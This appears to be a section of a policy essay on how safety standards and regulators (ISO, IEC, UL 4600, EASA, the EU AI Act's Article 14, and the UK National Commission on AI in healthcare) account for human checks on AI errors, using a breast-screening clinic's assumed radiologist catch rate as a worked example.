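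Hagiwara and colleagues argue that ISO 14971 does not fully capture risks such as misplaced trust in an AI. They are right that the standard offers little specific guidance on these risks, but its definition of misuse is broad enough to include them. Their overview of standards also omits IEC 62366, which covers usability.

IEC 62366 defines a *use error* to include a "lack of user action", which would cover a radiologist who does not look closely at an unmarked image. The manufacturer has to identify the situations in which a use error could cause harm, improve the interface during development, and test the final version with representative users. But the standard excludes *abnormal use*, a deliberate violation that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented through the interface. A manufacturer might classify a hurried radiologist's skipped check as abnormal use, but that would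 be hard to defend if the software could have withheld its result until the radiologist had recorded a reading.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users in the final test. Fifteen people can reveal a confusing button, but they are too few to show that users reliably catch the AI's errors. If each saw one wrong result and all 15 caught it, the true catch rate could still be as low as 82%, at 95% confidence. A test in which the AI is always right can't measure the catch rate. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices comes closer to measuring it by including a test of the clinician and device together.

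ISO 21448 covers harm that cars cause without malfunctioning, because the design has limits or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Ford's decision that its cars would not brake for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph is the kind of limit it covers. An engineer applying ISO 21448 would ask what a driver does when the car does not brake, including a driver whose short glances at the road keep resetting the driver monitoring system. US law does not require carmakers to follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

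### Driverless cars and aircraft

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles that operate without a human driver, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case (an assurance case about safety). The safety case has to address long lists of topics, including passengers, pedestrians and maintenance workers, so it still has to include claims about people even though the vehicle has no driver. For example, if a sensor is safe only when a technician cleans it every morning, the manufacturer has to explain why the cleaning will happen.

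UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicle is in use. A company could count how often technicians miss the morning cleaning and set a limit above which it must act.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI by its relationship to the person using it. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with one as a team. Level 2 has two forms. In *cooperation*, the AI carries out tasks that the person has assigned. In *collaboration*, the two work on a problem together and can change who does what. For collaboration, the applicant must design for "shared situation awareness". For example, if an AI proposes diverting to another airport, the pilot needs to know which weather report it used, and the AI needs a way to detect that the pilot has just heard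 the runway is closed.

EASA began turning this guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025. Its approach addresses whether the person and the machine have compatible process models, which neither the controllability rating nor a usability test fully covers. But a busy pilot may not use the channel a designer provides for sharing information, so simulator tests would still have to show that crews notice when the AI is working from old information.

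### AMLAS and SACE

An assurance case links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York have published two methods for building one. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers the learned component. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the autonomous system and the setting where it operates.

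AMLAS has six stages. The team defines what the component is for, sets its safety requirements, and then produces evidence about the training data, the training process, the performance of the finished model, and its installation in the larger system. The safety requirements come from an analysis of the larger system, which the team must do beforehand.

A claim about a human check therefore affects the requirement that the model must meet, which is set outside AMLAS. Suppose the breast clinic will accept one missed tumour in 100. If its radiologists catch 90% of the AI's misses, the AI may miss 10 and needs a sensitivity of 90%. If they catch only 35%, the AI may miss about 1.5 and needs a sensitivity of 98.5%. A team that assumed the higher catch rate when the lower one was true could follow AMLAS perfectly and prove that the model meets the wrong requirement.

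SACE starts with the operating context, including the people the system will deal with. The team identifies hazardous scenarios, decides how the system should operate safely, and derives the system's requirements. Later stages cover the design, possible failures, operation outside the intended conditions, and verification. For a self-adjusting infusion pump in intensive care, in one scenario the pump might reach its dose limit and call a nurse who is busy with another patient. The safety case would then include the claim that a nurse will respond within two minutes, and a reviewer could ask for evidence of it.

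| | AMLAS | SACE |
|---|---|---|
| What the team assures | The learned component | The autonomous system in its setting |
| Example of a claim | The model finds 90% of tumours in the test images | The patient stays safe when the pump reaches its dose limit |
| Where a human check appears | In the analysis that sets the component's requirements | In the operating concept and the system's requirements |
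| Evidence about the check | Not part of the component's case | Needed if the system's safety depends on it |

A SACE case can include an AMLAS case for each learned component. Hagiwara and colleagues rate how explicitly AMLAS models human-AI interaction as "minimal", which is accurate, but AMLAS is meant to cover only the component. SACE is meant for systems that act by themselves. For software that only advises, such as the breast-screening model, a team would have to adapt SACE or build the case for the clinician and software in another way.

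### A claim that radiologists catch 90% of the AI's misses

In the breast clinic, the relevant part of the assurance case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence in the risk file |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Of every 100 women with a tumour, no more than one goes home with a normal result because the AI missed it | The two claims below |
| Claim about the AI | It leaves no more than 10 of the 100 tumours unmarked | A test on 10,000 mammograms |
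| Claim about people | Radiologists find at least 90% of the tumours that the AI leaves unmarked | A procedure stating that a qualified radiologist reads every image |

The arithmetic is correct, since radiologists who overlook 10% of the 10 tumours the AI missed would let one through. But the evidence for that 10% shows only that radiologists carry out a review. If they actually catch 35% of the missed tumours, they overlook 65%, and 6.5 women go home with a wrong result. That is 6.5 times the harm the risk file assumed, and the ratio stays the same however accurate the AI is. A catch rate this low is plausible, because NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment found 39% of the cancers their AI missed, although that figure cannot be assumed to hold at another clinic.

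The clinic might still be right to use the AI. In the earlier example, the radiologist working alone missed 20 tumours in 100, so missing 6.5 would be a large improvement. The total would be higher if radiologists also dismissed some correct marks, and the case needs a separate claim about that. The problem with the risk file is that managers accepted a risk of one in 100 and may have relied on that figure for other decisions, such as withdrawing the second reader.

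The most direct evidence for the 90% figure would be a trial in which researchers plant cases the AI has missed among ordinary ones and count how many of the planted cases radiologists catch. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, radiologists would have to catch all of 29 planted cases, or all but one of at least 46. These numbers assume independent results, so 29 catches by one careful radiologist would be weak evidence of how the rest of the department performs.

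Planted errors should be rare, because people who expect one every few minutes search harder. During normal airport screening, software occasionally adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. A hospital could plant mammograms in a similar way if the software removed each one before it could reach a patient's record. Bainbridge's warning that artificial failures teach people to distrust a system applies less here, because the screener learns at once that the image was a test.

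Workload data would show whether the trial's result applies to the clinic. If radiologists caught 90% while reading 40 images in a session, the trial does not show that they would catch 90% when reading 120. The claim in the assurance case should therefore include the trial's conditions, such as the number of images per session and whether the AI's result appeared before the image. Reading times recorded by the software would then show whether the clinic still meets those conditions.

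Missed tumours are hard to monitor after launch because they are rare. In the invented test, about one unmarked image in 940 contained a tumour, so a second radiologist who re-read 1,000 of them would expect to find about one. The clinic can learn more from interval cancers by checking whether the AI marked the earlier mammogram and how long the radiologist looked at it. But the NHS invites women for screening every three years, so some of these cancers will take years to appear, and planted cases give an earlier warning. The assurance case should specify what happens when the catch rate falls below a set level, such as shortening the clinic's lists or restoring the second reader.

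### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Depending on the risk, the provider builds oversight measures into the product, specifies measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or does both.

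The provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and stop it safely. It must also enable them to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to follow the output automatically or trust it too much. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but not to systems that make diagnoses. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

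*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether requiring awareness is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that over-reliance also depends on the product's design and the conditions of use, while Article 14 places the duty mainly on providers. A provider can explain automation bias in a training module, but the hospital decides how many images a radiologist reads. An authority would also struggle to prove that someone was not "aware". In the experiments, even trained physicians followed wrong advice, which supports the doubt that awareness is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should draw on research into automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable.

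The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, explains that the supporting technical standards were not ready, so companies could not tell how to show that they complied. The dates now depend on the type of system:

| Type of system | When Article 14 applies |
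|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Not directly, because separate laws cover these products |

The full duty may not apply to medical devices even from the 2028 date. Under the amended text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, because other product law already gives equal or better protection. The Act affects vehicles indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 14 therefore does not directly protect a European driver who supervises lane centring.

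Older products may remain exempt for longer. Cooley notes that a manufacturer can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

The Omnibus also loosened a duty on training. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". General training has not reliably helped people catch errors, which limits how much this change matters.

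### Can an oversight rule make a weak system look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that most rely on abilities people do not have. Green's more serious criticism is that such policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm's errors by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, so the algorithm stays in use and the official takes the blame.

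Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, similarly says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, warns that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped or settled.

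Defenders of the AI Act can reply that other articles require high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data and adequate accuracy, and that Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain after those requirements are applied. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a person checks it. The Swedish and German screening studies also show that people and AI can work well together when someone designs and tests the arrangement, whereas Green's examples come mainly from government decisions in areas such as welfare and criminal sentencing.

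This answers the claim that the Act lets oversight replace accuracy, but not Green's point about ability. Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* people to notice errors and overrule the system, but it does not say what share of errors they must catch or explicitly require a test with planted errors. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether anyone catches the system's mistakes, so the risk file with the 90% figure could pass an inspection against these requirements.

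Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the algorithm was adopted. For a medical device, the evidence about oversight would support the assurance case's claim about people. The technical standards for the AI Act could require this evidence, and the postponement leaves time to add the requirement.

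### The UK National Commission and HSSIB

The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and its main conclusion is close to the socio-technical view of safety. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission concluded that regulators designed the current approach largely for products that change little, while an AI product can perform differently depending on the data, work routines and people around it.

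MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main proposals, under which the MHRA would authorise new AI models in stages so that hospitals first use them under close supervision. Monitoring would continue throughout a product's life, the public could search for safety information about a device, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers.

Another recommendation, according to HTN, is that contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should set out which risk controls each side will provide, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In the breast clinic, a contract could state that the manufacturer supplies planted test cases and the hospital limits the length of reading lists. The Commission also found that many manufacturers place their own AI products in Class I, the lowest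 risk class, which can mean that nobody outside the company examines its assumptions about users.

The Commission's evidence includes workshops with 78 members of the public, who called accuracy their top priority and human oversight a critical condition for using AI. Experiments suggest that these two wishes can conflict, because a person checking a very accurate AI may add more errors than they remove. According to Patient Safety Learning, healthcare professionals also told the Commission that a lack of AI training increases the risk of automation bias. That may be true, but the trials do not show that training solves the problem.

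The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examines patient safety problems in England without assigning blame. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026), it particularly welcomes the recommendation that the MHRA should give manufacturers guidance on including human factors in development, design and testing. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, also stressed that managing the safety of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation".

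HSSIB has begun to investigate *ambient voice technology*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Regulation covers this technology only in part. According to HTN, the MHRA does not regulate products as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The clinician's review is again part of the reason for lighter regulation. But if the software leaves an allergy out of the summary and a tired doctor approves it, the next doctor may prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. HSSIB's investigation is useful because it can examine how doctors review these notes even where no regulator has required the manufacturer to do so.

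The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists the first steps. The MHRA will use the third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators try out new approaches together, to test ways of monitoring AI devices after launch. It has promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December, and will consult next year on how to classify them. These commitments to develop rules do not yet place any new human factors requirements on manufacturers.

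### Cost and delay

Wider assurance takes time and money, and patients can suffer while they wait for a useful tool. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 76 more cancers among about 53,000 women than radiologists working without it. If a regulator delayed that system for a year in a service of the same size, radiologists would find many of those cancers later. Small companies that cannot afford the studies may also abandon useful products, leaving hospitals with fewer choices or none.

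The objection is strongest against demanding a large randomised trial for every product and every update. A software company may release several versions in the time it takes to count interval cancers. But much of the evidence about people takes far less work to gather than such a trial. If 20 radiologists each read 100 images at one minute per image, the test takes about 33 hours of their time in total. Five planted misses in each set would give 100 chances to catch an error. If the radiologists caught 90, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. That would rule out a catch rate of 35% under the conditions of the test, though it would not prove that the true rate is 90%.

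A more realistic test takes longer. Five misses in every 100 images is far above the rate in the clinic. At the clinical rate of one in 940, the same 100 chances would take 94,000 readings and nearly 1,600 hours, so a manufacturer would have to compromise or plant cases during ordinary work. A hazard analysis also adds time. The Radixact team estimated 200 to 250 hours for a study like theirs.

Skipping this work can also waste money. A few weeks of observation in several practices might have shown that general practitioners would find the AI stethoscope awkward, before the researchers equipped 96 practices with it.

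A regulator could limit the burden by requiring evidence in proportion to the credit a manufacturer claims for human review. If the maker of the breast-screening model claimed no credit for the radiologist's review, it would not have to prove a catch rate, but would have to show that missing 10 tumours in 100 is acceptable. If it claimed a 90% catch rate, it would have to support that figure. A manufacturer whose software only sorts a reading list, with two radiologists still reading every image unaided, might need little more than a usability test.

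Staged authorisation is another compromise, which lets some patients benefit early while the hospital collects evidence. But the "close supervision" in the first stage is also a human check, and supervisors may miss the same errors as anyone else. The first hospitals would need planted cases from the start and enough staff to act on the results. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it now needs.
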